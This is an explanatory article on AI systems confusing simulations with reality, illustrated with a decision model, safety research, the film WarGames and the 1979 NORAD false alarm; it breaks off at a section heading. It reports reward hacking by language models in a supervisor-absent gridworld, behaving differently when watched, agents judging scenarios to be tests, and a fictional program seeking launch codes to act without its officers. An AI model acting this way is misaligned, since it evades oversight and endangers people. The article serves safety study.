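# When an AI system cannot tell a game or simulation from reality

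## How a machine could fail to tell a game from reality

Engineers build and test many AI systems in artificial settings such as board games, video games, physics simulators, mock computer networks and staged crises. Mistakes there do little harm, even when a system makes thousands of them in an afternoon. The same system, or a similar one, may later steer a robot, run commands on live computers or advise people in a real crisis, with no guarantee that it will behave differently. A program can receive the same stream of numbers or text from a game as from the real world, and a rule for choosing moves in the game will keep producing moves in the real world. The best-known example is the fictional military program in the film *WarGames* (1983), which plays nuclear war as a game.

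A system may mistake simulated events for real ones, for instance when practice data reach a live warning system and set off a real response. It may also mistake real things for parts of a simulation, and break into a company's server because it assumes somebody set the server up as a target. A simulation therefore needs two barriers, one to keep simulated events from reaching equipment that acts on the world and another to keep the player's actions from affecting anything outside the simulation.

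Either way, the behaviour alone does not show what caused it. The system may have been unable to tell the difference, could tell but had no reason to act on it, or had the evidence but explained it away. A fix for one of these causes can be useless for another. A small numerical example shows how they differ, but it requires some definitions first.

### Terms

A system's *specification* is everything its designers give it to define what it should do: its objective, rules, instructions and limits. The *objective* is the score or goal that they build or train the system to pursue. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) compares what designers want, what they write down and what the system then does, using the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The designers want the robot to be reasonably quick and to break nothing, so they write a formula that rewards distance from other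 objects and subtracts points for slowness. The formula stands in for what they want, usually imperfectly. When a system scores well on the objective as written but defeats what its designers intended, researchers call this *specification gaming*. Animals can do it too. Rudner and Toner describe a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish for bringing litter to its handler, and began hoarding the litter and tearing off small pieces to earn more fish.

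An *observation* is the input a system receives, as distinct from the state of the world that produced it. An observation can misrepresent that state even in ordinary settings. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) opens with a robot navigating an office building, where a T-junction sometimes looks like an L-junction.

A *simulation* is an artificial environment whose builders intend its events to have no effect outside it. Because the definition depends on intent, a mock network that someone accidentally connected to the internet is still a simulation, even though its events have effects outside it.

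*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later encounters. Moving from a game to the real world is an awkward distribution shift, because the consequences of the system's actions change but what it observes may not.

### Strike or hold

A program has two moves, strike and hold. The world it acts in is either a game or real, and the designers value the outcomes like this:

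| | The world is a game | The world is real |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | +1 | −100 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the world is real, and a strike is worth 1 in a game and −100 in reality, the expected value of a strike is (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−100) = 1 − 101p. Holding is worth 0, so striking is the better choice only if p is below 1/101, or about 1%. At p = 5%, a strike has an expected value of −4.05, even though there is a 95% chance that the world is a game.

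The threshold depends on the stakes, and would fall to about 0.01% if a real strike had a payoff of −10,000 instead of −100. With the payoff at −100, a program that picks the likelier world and then acts as if it were certain strikes at every p below 50%, far above the threshold. At p = 49%, its average result is −48.49. Kaelbling and colleagues make the general point that the most probable state of the world may be good enough to act on in some cases, but that an agent must take its degree of uncertainty into account to act well.

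With these figures, mistaking reality for the game is much worse than the opposite mistake. It loses the program 100 points, while a program that mistakes the game for reality holds and forgoes only one. In other cases, mistaking the game for reality can be worse. If the incoming attack is simulated but the missiles launched in response are real, believing the attack is real kills people.

Now suppose that the program strikes in the real world. It could have got there in four ways.

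### Identical observations

The game and the real world may look the same to the program. Kaelbling and colleagues set out the standard formal model for such situations, the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each action in each state, and an observation function, which specifies how likely each observation is, given the action taken and the resulting state. The program receives observations but not the state itself, so its *policy*, the rule by which it picks actions, can depend only on these observations. If the real world and the game produce the same observations with the same probabilities, whatever the program does, then every policy must act the same way in both.

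Neither a cleverer program nor one that chooses at random changes this. If a program strikes with probability q, it earns q(1 − 101p) on average, so the best q is always 0 or 1.

Memory can help a program tell apart situations that look the same. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a row of four squares in which the third is the goal and the other three look exactly alike. A program starts with an equal chance of being in each of the three lookalikes and tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west. If it does not then see the goal, it should assign a probability of 10% to the first square and 45% each to the second and fourth. After another attempt with the same result, the probability for the fourth square rises to 73.6%. This running set of probabilities is the program's *belief state*, and it summarises everything useful in the past. Memory helps here because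 the lookalike squares differ in what happens next. It cannot help a program distinguish a game from the real world if the two match move for move.

A program in this position can avoid doing harm if it has a correct p and p is above 1/101, because it then holds back in both worlds and gives up the point. But if the world is real only one time in 200, striking gains 0.495 points on average, and a program that reasons flawlessly will sooner or later hit something real. Better reasoning would not prevent this, because the program lacks the information to tell which of the 200 occasions it is facing.

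An independent source of evidence will help. Suppose the program can call an observer outside the game who answers correctly 95% of the time in either world, and that p, the probability that the world is real, starts at 5%. Without the call, the program's best move is to hold, which scores 0. With the call, the program should strike if the answer is "game", which lowers p to about 0.3%, and hold if the answer is "real", which raises p to 50%. This policy scores an average of 0.65 a round, minus any penalty for the call. The benefit depends heavily on the observer's accuracy, and the average falls to 0.06 if the observer is right only 85% of the time.

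The tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues work through in detail, is similar. There are two doors, and the agent gets −100 for opening the one with a tiger behind it and +10 for opening the other. Listening gives −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. An agent with one move left should open a door only if it puts the chance of a tiger behind it below 10%. If it has no idea where the tiger is, opening a door would give it −45 on average, so it should listen. In the POMDP framework, the agent evaluates an action that gathers information as it does any other, by its immediate reward and the later rewards it makes possible.

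The observer must be independent of the feed the program already has. A second screen that draws on the same simulator will match the first in both worlds, so p does not change.

### The same score in both worlds

The program could instead have excellent information but an objective that gives a strike +1 whether or not the world is real. The expected score of a strike is then (1 − p) + p, which is 1 for every p, so the program strikes whether p is 5%, 50% or 100%. Even if it estimates p carefully, the estimate doesn't affect what it does.

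The observer who was worth 0.65 a round is worth nothing here, because the program strikes whichever answer it gets. At p = 5%, the designers still lose 4.05 a round, as they did before they had the telephone. Even a perfect observer would not help, because the fault is in the specification and evidence about the world does not fix it.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) draws the same distinction formally. Each of its small grid environments has a reward that the agent receives and a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers want. Leike and colleagues call a problem a robustness problem if the two functions are identical and a specification problem if they differ. Two learning agents of the time became quite good at collecting the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden measure in the specification problems. Leike and colleagues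 had expected this, because neither agent had a way to handle a reward that leaves something out.

People write objectives with +1 in both columns by accident, because they are thinking about the game when they write the score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the true reward is too complex to codify exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy for it. The paper also assumes that, once the true reward is fixed, the proxy is statistically independent of the environment the agent acts in. Under this assumption, the form of the score holds no information about where the agent is, so the agent cannot conclude that it is in a game because its score was written for one.

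One of the grid environments, Absent Supervisor, closely resembles strike-or-hold. A short route to the goal crosses a tile that the designers want the agent to avoid. The agent loses points there only if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes, and it can see whether one is. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four language models from 2025 on a text version. All four preferred the short route with or without the supervisor. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden one. The models seemed to have information about the supervisor without acting on it. The experiment does not quite establish this, because the prompts included the grid and the available moves but did not mention rewards or safety, so the models may not have realised that there was anything to take into account. When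 Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, the gap between the visible and hidden rewards grew.

Absent Supervisor is also a warning against treating the ability to tell a test from the real thing as a safeguard in itself. An agent that perfectly pursued the visible reward would behave well only when it knew the supervisor was present. Leike and colleagues compare this to the diesel cars that behaved differently when their software detected an emissions test.

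Designers can fix this directly by putting the −100 into the objective, or by adding a limit such as a ban on striking without a person's approval, but only if they have thought of the case. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method that requires less foresight. In its running example, an engineer writes a score for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. She never considers lava, and a robot that takes the score literally drives into it. The method treats the written score as evidence of what the engineer wanted in the settings she had in mind. If two possible scores would have produced the same behaviour in those settings, they remain equally credible, whichever one she wrote.

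In strike-or-hold, the method starts with the +1 that the designers assigned to a strike with the game in mind. That score fits two readings equally well. A strike could be worth +1 everywhere, or +1 in the game and −100 in reality. If the program gives each reading a probability of one half, a real strike has an expected score of (1 − 100)/2, or −49.5. The program then gains by striking only if p, the probability that the situation is real, is below 1/50.5, about 2%. A cautious program that plans for the worse reading returns to the original threshold of 1/101. In both cases the choice depends on p again, so the observer's answer matters too.

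The method works only if the program knows which settings the designers had in mind and has the right reading among its candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested it in small grid environments. Four years later, Rudner and Toner judged that the methods then available were either hard to implement or too costly for many applications, and that they offered no guarantees. Telling a system plainly what the goal is can also fall short. In another of the grid environments, a race around a circuit, Çağatan and Zhao instructed one model to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, less than half the score that the model's reasoning variant reached without the instruction.

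### Training that contained only the game

Suppose next that the designers did write the −100 penalty into the objective, then trained the program by trial and reward (*reinforcement learning*) entirely inside the game. The penalty never applies during training, so it has no influence on what the program learns. The rules "always strike", "strike unless the world is real" and "strike whenever the training logo is on the screen" all earn the maximum score. The score doesn't favor any of them because they produce the same actions in training, even though they would not all produce the same action in reality. The usual example of what can result is the video game CoinRun, in which an agent learned the wrong goal from its training levels.

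*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* when it can produce many different models that do equally well on new test cases from the training domain. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used to start training, then determine which model it produces.

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest illustration is a textbook model of an epidemic, in which people pass from susceptible to infected to recovered. It has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early in an outbreak, nearly everyone is susceptible and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early data determine only that difference, not β and D individually. A disease with β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 1.2 per day and D = 1 day. But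 in the model, about 30% of the population is infected at once at the peak of the first disease, compared with about 1.5% for the second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of values that fit the observed infections identically but predict peaks orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure started.

Large neural networks behave in much the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test images the copies performed almost identically, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7%, and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the distorted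 ones.

They distinguish this from training data that favour the wrong rule. Doctors had drawn ink around the skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a classifier trained on the photographs came to rely on the ink. The marks predicted the diagnosis in those photographs, so any top-scoring model had to use them, and every copy would share the defect. Training on the game alone, by contrast, favours no rule about reality. Two copies of the strike-or-hold program might score identically in every test anyone ran, yet one might strike in the real world while the other held.

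Limited training can also have the same effect as missing information. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot that feeds the otters in zoos. A hand-drawn map unambiguously identifies the otter enclosure, but the robot learned to read such maps from a limited set of zoos and will misread some new ones. It could instead peek through the windows of each enclosure, which finds the otters 95% of the time. Reading the map works better in every training zoo, so the robot learns to do that. In a new zoo, peeking works better if the robot misreads more than one map in twenty.

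Formally, limited training leaves a range of possible worlds consistent with what the agent has encountered. Acting in a new situation is like acting in one world drawn from that range, with no indication of which. This makes the problem partially observable even if the agent can see everything around it. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the policy that does best in this problem also has the highest expected return in new situations, provided that the initial assumptions about the range are right. In strike-or-hold, the problem would remain even if the real world carried a plain banner reading LIVE, because a program that has only encountered a banner reading EXERCISE has learned nothing about what LIVE implies.

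This fault comes from training, and more of the same training will not correct it. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which are inputs chosen to expose differences that ordinary testing misses, and extra criteria for choosing among models that tie on the ordinary test. Because the models tie, it should be possible to choose the better one with little or no loss of ordinary performance. For the strike-or-hold program, this means showing it cases in which the world is real and a strike loses 100. But somebody has to stage those cases, since nobody trains a program by letting it fire real missiles, and the program may learn to recognise the staging.

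### Discounted evidence

In the remaining case, the program has the right objective, adequate training and informative observations, but draws the wrong conclusion from what it observes. Suppose it starts at p = 1%, almost exactly the break-even point, and then receives a clue that is 20 times likelier if the world is real. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 20, from 1:99 to 20:99, so p should rise to 20/119, or about 17%, and the expected loss from a strike should rise to about 16 points. A program that treats the clue as equally likely in a game stays at 1% and calculates an expected loss of a hundredth of a point. If it had started at 0.9%, it would calculate a small expected gain and strike, even though p should have risen to about 15% after the clue.

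The error grows as evidence accumulates. Three independent clues of that strength should raise p from 1% to 98.8%. The program that gives them no weight stays at 1%, and a fourth clue will not change that, because the program treats any detail, however odd, as something a thorough designer might have put into a simulation.

Language models do write down thoughts of this kind. *Trilemma* (2026) sorts sentences from the reasoning of AI agents by whether they treat the situation as constructed. In one example, an agent notices an odd detail and is unsure whether it could be a clue that something is wrong or "it might just be a scenario-writing quirk". The scheme counts a hedged sentence like this if the agent seriously entertains the idea. It also separates agents that only notice something artificial in the mechanics, such as a clock that advances only when they act, from agents that believe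 the people and the data are invented. This distinction is useful because a strange clock is weak evidence about whether the people are real. The sentences alone don't show that the thought changed what the agent did.

A program is sometimes right to discount a clue. If the makers of exercises really do plant such details, the clue is about as likely in an exercise as in reality, rather than 20 times likelier in reality, and the program is right to keep its estimate that the situation is real near 1%. How often simulations contain that kind of detail is a question of fact. But if a program starts at 1% because nearly every situation it meets is an exercise, it makes a mistake if it also dismisses the clue for that reason, because it has then counted the same fact twice.

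This is a fault of reasoning, and extra evidence may not correct it, because the program can explain away the outside observer as one more character in the script. The fix has to change how the program judges the likelihood of the clue in a game and in reality. Training could include clues that turn out to be genuine and penalise the program for dismissing them. Designers could also reserve a signal that they never imitate in any exercise, which would make it far more likely in reality than in a game, but this works only if the program has good reason to trust that they keep to it. Where the program cannot tell whether the situation is real, designers could require it to hold back whenever it has met a serious clue, which loses it one point if the situation is a game.

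### Working out which reason applies

All of these programs strike, so the strike alone is poor evidence of which fault caused it, and a real system may have several faults at once. Changing one thing and observing the result is more informative. If the program stops striking once it has an independent source of evidence, it probably lacked information before. If it strikes even though its own estimate of p is high, the fault is likely in its objective. If its estimate stays low despite a strong clue, that suggests bad reasoning, at least if there is an independent way to judge the clue's strength.

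The test that D'Amour and colleagues used can also check for underspecification in training here. It involves training several copies of the model with different random seeds and testing them on the staged real case. Wide disagreement among the copies is a sign of underspecification. Asking one finished model the same question many times is no substitute, because its answers can agree even when the task is underspecified. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) studied gaps in instructions rather than in training, by giving coding models underspecified versions of standard programming tasks. On one set of short Python problems, ten attempts at the same task produced programs with indistinguishable behaviour for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model. In those cases, the model had settled on one reading and gave no sign that there were others.

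Good behaviour can mislead in the same way. Another grid environment contains a tile that may shut the agent down for the rest of the episode, and the designers want an agent that doesn't try to avoid it. In Çağatan and Zhao's experiments, the reasoning model Qwen3-235B-Thinking got close to the maximum hidden score. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect, and when the shutdown came it concluded that the object "must have been picked up".

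## WarGames (1983): a program that plays nuclear war as a game

John Badham's film *WarGames* begins in a missile silo, where two officers receive an order to launch. They do not know whether it is an exercise, a war or a fault in the equipment. The senior officer takes his hand off the key and apologises, while the junior officer points a gun at him. The order turns out to be a drill, which 22% of crews fail in the same way, according to Classici Stranieri's plot summary, *WarGames*. John McKittrick, a computer specialist at NORAD, the North American air defence command, concludes that "they knew what it meant to turn the key" (quoted in Mandel's 2021 essay on the film, *Is this a game, or is it real?*). He gets the crews replaced with a computer.

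The officer who refused had the same information as the one with the gun. Like the program in the strike-or-hold example, he could not tell whether the situation was real, and he held back because of what a real launch would do. The military considered this a failure because it would have wanted him to fire in a real war. McKittrick's remedy removes the people who cared whether the situation was real, but does not make the system any better at telling an exercise from a war.

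The replacement is the War Operation Plan Response computer, or WOPR. McKittrick explains that it plays war games around the clock using "all available information on the state of the world", estimates Soviet responses, counts the dead and "looks for ways to improve the score". Its designer, Stephen Falken, wanted a way to practise nuclear war harmlessly. In dialogue quoted on the fan site Movie Mistakes, he says the computers were to "learn from mistakes we couldn't afford to make". Such mistakes are harmless only while the program's moves stay inside the game, and once the military connects it to the launch system, those moves can launch real missiles.

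David Lightman, a teenager in Seattle, reaches the WOPR while dialling telephone numbers in search of a games company. He logs in with the password "Joshua", the name of Falken's dead son, which the characters then use for the program. Joshua suggests chess, but David asks for Global Thermonuclear War. In the dialogue quoted in FunTrivia's *Wargames 1983*, the program replies "Fine" and lets him pick a side. He picks the Soviet Union. He later breaks the connection, but the program keeps playing. When David reaches it again and asks whether it is still in the game, it answers "Of course" and adds that it should reach Defcon 1, the highest state of alert, and "release my missiles in 28 hours".

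### Phantom missiles and real launches

The world now comes close to war because the officers at NORAD mistake simulated missiles for real ones and the program treats the launch of real missiles as a move in a game.

Joshua sends NORAD's screens false reports of Soviet bombers, submarines and finally a mass missile attack. A plot summary from the University of Padua describes this as an attempt to get the Americans to "move", as if it were their turn. General Beringer, the commander, prepares to retaliate. He wants to respond to a real attack, but his screens show what the program sends them. Falken, whom David has tracked down in retirement, tells Beringer that the blips are "phantoms".

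The officers then wait. When bases that appear on the screens as under attack report that they are unharmed, NORAD prepares to call off the retaliation. Waiting works like listening at the doors in the tiger problem. If the attack were real, the officers could lose missiles on the ground, but waiting gives them evidence that does not pass through the WOPR.

The news that no missiles have landed stops the officers, who had believed the attack was real. It does not correct Joshua's mistake, because the program invented the missiles itself. Joshua starts searching for the launch codes so that it can fire without the officers, and it is much less clear what fact would stop it.

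David also makes a mistake, by ignoring a good clue. As Mandel recounts, his hacker friends tell him that the machine is probably military, but he insists on getting in because "I want to play those games". Unlike the program, he cares whether the war is real, and once a news broadcast makes him realise what he has started, he spends the rest of the film trying to stop it.

### "What's the difference?"

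After the program announces its countdown, David types, "Is this a game or is it real?" The program replies, "What's the difference?" Critics have usually taken this to mean that the program cannot tell a game from reality. Mandel quotes the historian Paul Edwards, who wrote in *The Closed World* (1996) that "Joshua has neither comprehension of, nor stakes in, reality" and compared the program to a child playing a game.

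Edwards's sentence identifies two problems with Joshua, which match two of the four reasons why a program might strike in the real world. Joshua cannot tell a game from a war because it lacks comprehension, and it has no reason to care which one it is in because it has nothing at stake.

Some evidence supports the first diagnosis. The WOPR's exercises run on current data about the world, so its inputs during an exercise may look just like those during a war. It has also fought World War III many times as a game and never for real, which is a good reason to expect another game.

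But the program needs different commands to simulate a launch and to carry one out. It can run a simulated war without a launch code, and does so repeatedly at the end of the film. To fire the actual missiles, it needs the code and has to work it out. This doesn't prove that the program understands the difference, because games have locks and passwords too, and it could treat the code as one more puzzle. Still, a designer could easily have used this difference to signal to the program that a launch was real.

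The program's objective is better evidence, and it supports the second diagnosis. When David asks for its primary goal, it answers "to win the game", according to Classici Stranieri. A win counts the same whether the missiles are real or simulated, so Joshua's question works as a literal reply to David.

A contributor to Movie Mistakes suggests programming the computer not to waste physical resources, so that it would be reluctant to use its actual warheads. This is the right kind of fix because it penalizes real launches. As in strike-or-hold, the penalty would have to be large, because after thousands of exercises the program has good reason to expect another one. But a program that holds because of the penalty also holds in every exercise it can't distinguish from a war, so it can no longer practise. To play freely in exercises and hold in a war, it needs both the penalty and a signal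 that the launch is real, such as the demand for a launch code.

### The tic-tac-toe ending

The officers cannot switch the program off, because the missiles will launch if the computer goes down. They also fail to log in and cancel the countdown. Falken and David instead get the program to play tic-tac-toe against itself, which produces a long series of draws. In IMDb's account, Joshua then obtains the launch code, but before firing it runs through all the nuclear wars it has devised and finds that they end in stalemate too, with the result "WINNER: NONE". Shmoop's *WarGames Quotes* gives the program's conclusion as "A strange game. The only winning move is not to play." The program then offers a game of chess and gives up control of the missiles.

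In those lines, the program still treats nuclear war as a game, one whose only fault is that nobody can win, and chess as a better one. It doesn't mention that the missiles are real or that people would die, so the lines don't show that it has understood what nuclear war is, though a viewer could easily think they do.

Falken also wanted to teach this lesson. He tells David and David's friend Jennifer that he could never get Joshua to learn futility, the idea that "there's a time when you should just give up". His example is tic-tac-toe, which Jennifer stopped playing because it always ends in a tie. Sullivan (2017), in *Perfectly sums up the self-destructive nature of war*, likewise takes the ending as a lesson about stalemate.

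The program already had casualty figures when it announced that it would release its missiles. It offered David "projected kill ratios", and he read out that 72 million people would be dead, but it kept playing. The deaths may still be part of its score, since McKittrick says the program counts them, and a war without a winner might be one in which both sides lose too many people. By the end of the film, its estimate of whether it can win has changed, but there is no sign that it has learned anything about whether the deaths would be real.

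Suppose a win adds W points and the deaths subtract D points, whoever wins. The program launches if its chance of winning is greater than D/W. With W = 1,000 and D = 72, one point for each million dead, it launches at any chance above 7.2%. The simulated wars bring the chance down to zero, so it stops. W and D have not changed, and the probability that the war is real does not appear in the formula. If a single scenario had offered a 10% chance of winning, the program would have launched, for an average gain of 28 points.

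If the deaths carry no penalty, the ending is even more fragile. A draw and refusing to play are then both worth 0, so the program has no reason to prefer peace to a drawn war.

Whoever writes the scoring rules decides what counts as a win. Falken complains that the war room believes in winnable nuclear wars with "acceptable losses". Mandel connects this to Presidential Directive 59, which President Carter signed in 1980. It called for the United States to be able to fight so that an adversary would fail to achieve its war aims and would suffer more than it gained. A program that scored its wars by this standard might well find some winners. *War Games and Grim Warnings*, a post from Purdue University's cybersecurity programme cyberTAP, similarly argues that a real computer would pick the winner from numbers such as deaths or economic damage. If 72 million people died on one side and 90 million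 on the other, the first side could count as having won by 18 million.

The result also depends on the opponent. Tic-tac-toe ends in a draw when neither side makes a mistake, and Joshua was playing against itself. A good player often beats a careless one. The war scenarios rest on the program's own estimates of how Soviet commanders would respond. The missiles stay in their silos because no scenario produces a winner under those estimates, but other estimates could have produced one.

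### Mandel's reading of the screens

Mandel disputes the idea that Joshua's reply, "What's the difference?", merely exposes a limitation of machines. She objects to treating games as something childish that people should leave behind, and cites as one example Esther MacCallum-Stewart, who calls *WarGames* a "children's film" about games making people unthinking. Mandel argues that computer games were never separate from real life, since the world on the screen is fictional but the player's actions and the machine's operations are real. She therefore considers Joshua's question more pressing than David's, because it raises whether and how the distinction matters.

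She supports this with the film's two climaxes. In the first, the officers have to disbelieve their screens, because no missiles are coming. In the second, the screens show tic-tac-toe and then one simulated war after another. Those wars aren't real either, but they are evidence of what the program is doing, and it is about to fire real missiles. An officer who learned from the first climax to ignore anything unreal on the screens would miss the danger in the second. It is more useful to ask what process is producing the images and what else it controls.

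This is good advice for people watching screens, but the difference between a simulated launch and a real one is no less important, because Beringer still has to find out whether missiles are on their way. Mandel's reading shows that Joshua's reply is weak evidence that it couldn't tell the two apart, since the same words can be a reasonable challenge to the question. It doesn't establish what Joshua could or couldn't detect.

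### What a film can establish

The film does not settle which diagnosis is right. The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, gave Joshua a line that fits both. Because Joshua is fictional, nobody can rerun the program with a different objective, or give it a reliable signal that the missiles are real and see whether it stops.

The learning is also the least believable part of the story. The ReelViews review *WarGames (United States, 1983)* finds the film less credible once the computer starts "learning". A program can play every possible game of tic-tac-toe, but that gives it no information about missiles, and the film doesn't explain how the computer gets from tic-tac-toe to a conclusion about nuclear war.

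The film's scenario is internally consistent and requires neither a malfunction nor hostility. Joshua pursues the goal its designer gave it, and the danger comes from combining that goal with access to the missiles. The same program would have been harmless on a computer that could not launch anything. Badham was more concerned with the access. In an interview quoted in TCM's *War Games*, he warned about how much authority people delegate to computers. Because the story is fictional, it is not evidence of how often real programs end up in Joshua's position.

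The officers' mistake had a real precedent. According to Mental Floss' *15 Surprising Facts About WarGames*, Parkes was wondering aloud whether anyone would believe that a boy trying to play a computer game could fool the entire US military. Lasker then turned on the news and heard Walter Cronkite report that a simulation tape had made the United States believe it was under Soviet nuclear attack.

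## The 1979 NORAD false alarm: test data shown as a real attack

The news that Lasker heard seems to have been about an alarm at NORAD's headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, on 9 November 1979. Some writers credit this alarm with inspiring *WarGames*, as does the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, which also misdates the film to 1980. The anecdote in Mental Floss supports only a weaker link, because the screenwriters already had their plot when they heard the news. A draft of the script from before November 1979 would be better evidence than the anecdote.

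The attack shown on NORAD's screens in 1979 was a test scenario that people had written to check how the warning computers performed, whereas in the film a program invents the attack.

### Six minutes or eight

Within two weeks of the alarm, US Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained it to President Carter in a memo that has since been declassified (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*). He wrote that a "test attack scenario" had entered NORAD's automated missile-warning display. The display showed more than 200 incoming missiles from submarines alone.

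NORAD's computers passed warnings on automatically. The same attack therefore appeared at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, and at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) says the attack also appeared at the Pentagon's alternate command centre. A later Archive briefing puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400.

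Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces went on higher alert. Wright writes that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, and Kimball (2019) writes that both forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered any higher alert for nuclear forces. Brown's version seems more likely. He had a motive to be reassuring, but he was writing in secret to a president who could check. SAC did send its bomber crews to start their engines during the alarms of June 1980, and later writers may have confused those alarms with this one.

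The accounts also differ on timing. Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within sixty seconds, that NORAD's staff began to notice them after about a minute, and that a conference of senior officers judged the attack unreal less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation says the test data were on the live system for three minutes, and that NORAD concluded eight minutes after they appeared that no attack was under way. Both figures could be right if the conference reached its judgment before NORAD formally declared its view. Either delay left little margin, because a president would have had between three and seven minutes to order retaliation, according to the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later director of the CIA.

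### How the test reached the live system

Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that a NORAD staff member had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, and Wright repeats this version. The National Security Archive calls it a distortion. According to the Archive, NORAD was testing its new 427M computer system with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated attack "was inexplicably transferred" to the regular warning display. In *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an article for the Air Force's 21st Space Wing, Dave Smith writes that the testers meant to use an off-line backup system but ran the scenario on the operational one. He also writes that the command centres notified the president. This is probably wrong, because Brown's memo describes a conference one level below the one that would have included Carter, and the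 officials there saw no need to go further.

These versions overlap, since a software test can also run from a tape. They differ over whether a person put the scenario into the wrong machine or the equipment let it through, and NORAD never found out which. A review board spent four months on the question and ran its last test in February 1980. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that the board could not replicate the "precise mode of failure" of a device called the Message Generator Recorder. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both, so the story of the technician and the tape remains unconfirmed.

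NORAD had seen the danger of testing so close to the live system. Its officers told Senator Gary Hart that they had recommended a separate computer for tests, but that the request had failed for lack of funds. NORAD received the money after the false alarm. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, put the cost of a separate test centre at $16 million.

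### Silent satellites

The screens showed the content of a warning, such as how many missiles were coming, but not its origin, so a message from the test scenario looked the same as one based on satellite data. Brown conceded that the operations staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and he thought they were right to start the alert procedures. With only the NORAD display to go on, they were in the same position as the strike-or-hold program whose observations are identical in the game and in reality.

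*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, describes the system's safeguard against misleading data, which was to detect missiles in two physically different ways. Satellites picked up the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor, and a few minutes later ground radars picked up the missile itself. Something on the ground that looks like a rocket motor in infrared is unlikely to show up on radar as a missile.

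This check fails when a simulation imitates both kinds of sensor. According to Dave Smith, the test included hundreds of artificial launch messages from both the radars and the satellites. The radar and satellite messages would have confirmed each other inside NORAD's computer.

A second route for the data exposed the test. The satellites and the main radar for detecting submarine missiles sent their readings directly to the other command posts as well as to NORAD, so officers at SAC and the Pentagon could compare NORAD's picture with the original readings. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars detected none of the 200 submarine missiles. Wright recounts that staff at the warning centre also contacted the radar sites and learned that the radars were not detecting an attack.

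It was important that somebody established that the sensors were working. Suppose an officer gives even odds that the attack is real, and that working satellites would miss a mass attack one time in 1,000 and show nothing 99% of the time when there is no attack. An empty satellite display then cuts the probability of an attack from 50% to about 0.1%. If the satellites are out of order, the display is empty either way and the probability stays at 50%. (These figures are invented, but the real ones must have had the same shape for the officers' reasoning to work.)

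Scott Sagan, a political scientist whom the National Security Archive cites, argues that the false alarms could have gone much worse if Soviet missile tests had been taking place at the same time. The concern was realistic, because on 15 March 1980 Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands for training, and one appeared to have a possible impact point in the United States. If NORAD's test data had reached the live displays during that launch, the sensors would have shown four missiles while the displays showed hundreds. The mismatch would still have suggested an error, but it would have been much less reassuring than sensors showing no missiles at all.

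The officers also had good reason to doubt any alarm. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences held between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate possible threats to North America, none of which turned out to be an attack. This experience helps people stay calm, but it could also lead them to explain away a real warning. Marshal Shulman (1979), a State Department adviser, wrote a week after the November alarm that such alerts were not rare and that there was "a complacency" about handling them. After the later alarms, Hart and Goldwater questioned whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first.

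By the time the test was recognised, fighters and a command plane had taken off in response to the simulated missiles, and anyone in the Soviet Union who detected them would have seen real American preparations. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists later asked whether an American false alarm could set off a Soviet one and start a chain reaction, a US defence official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

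### Two more leaks

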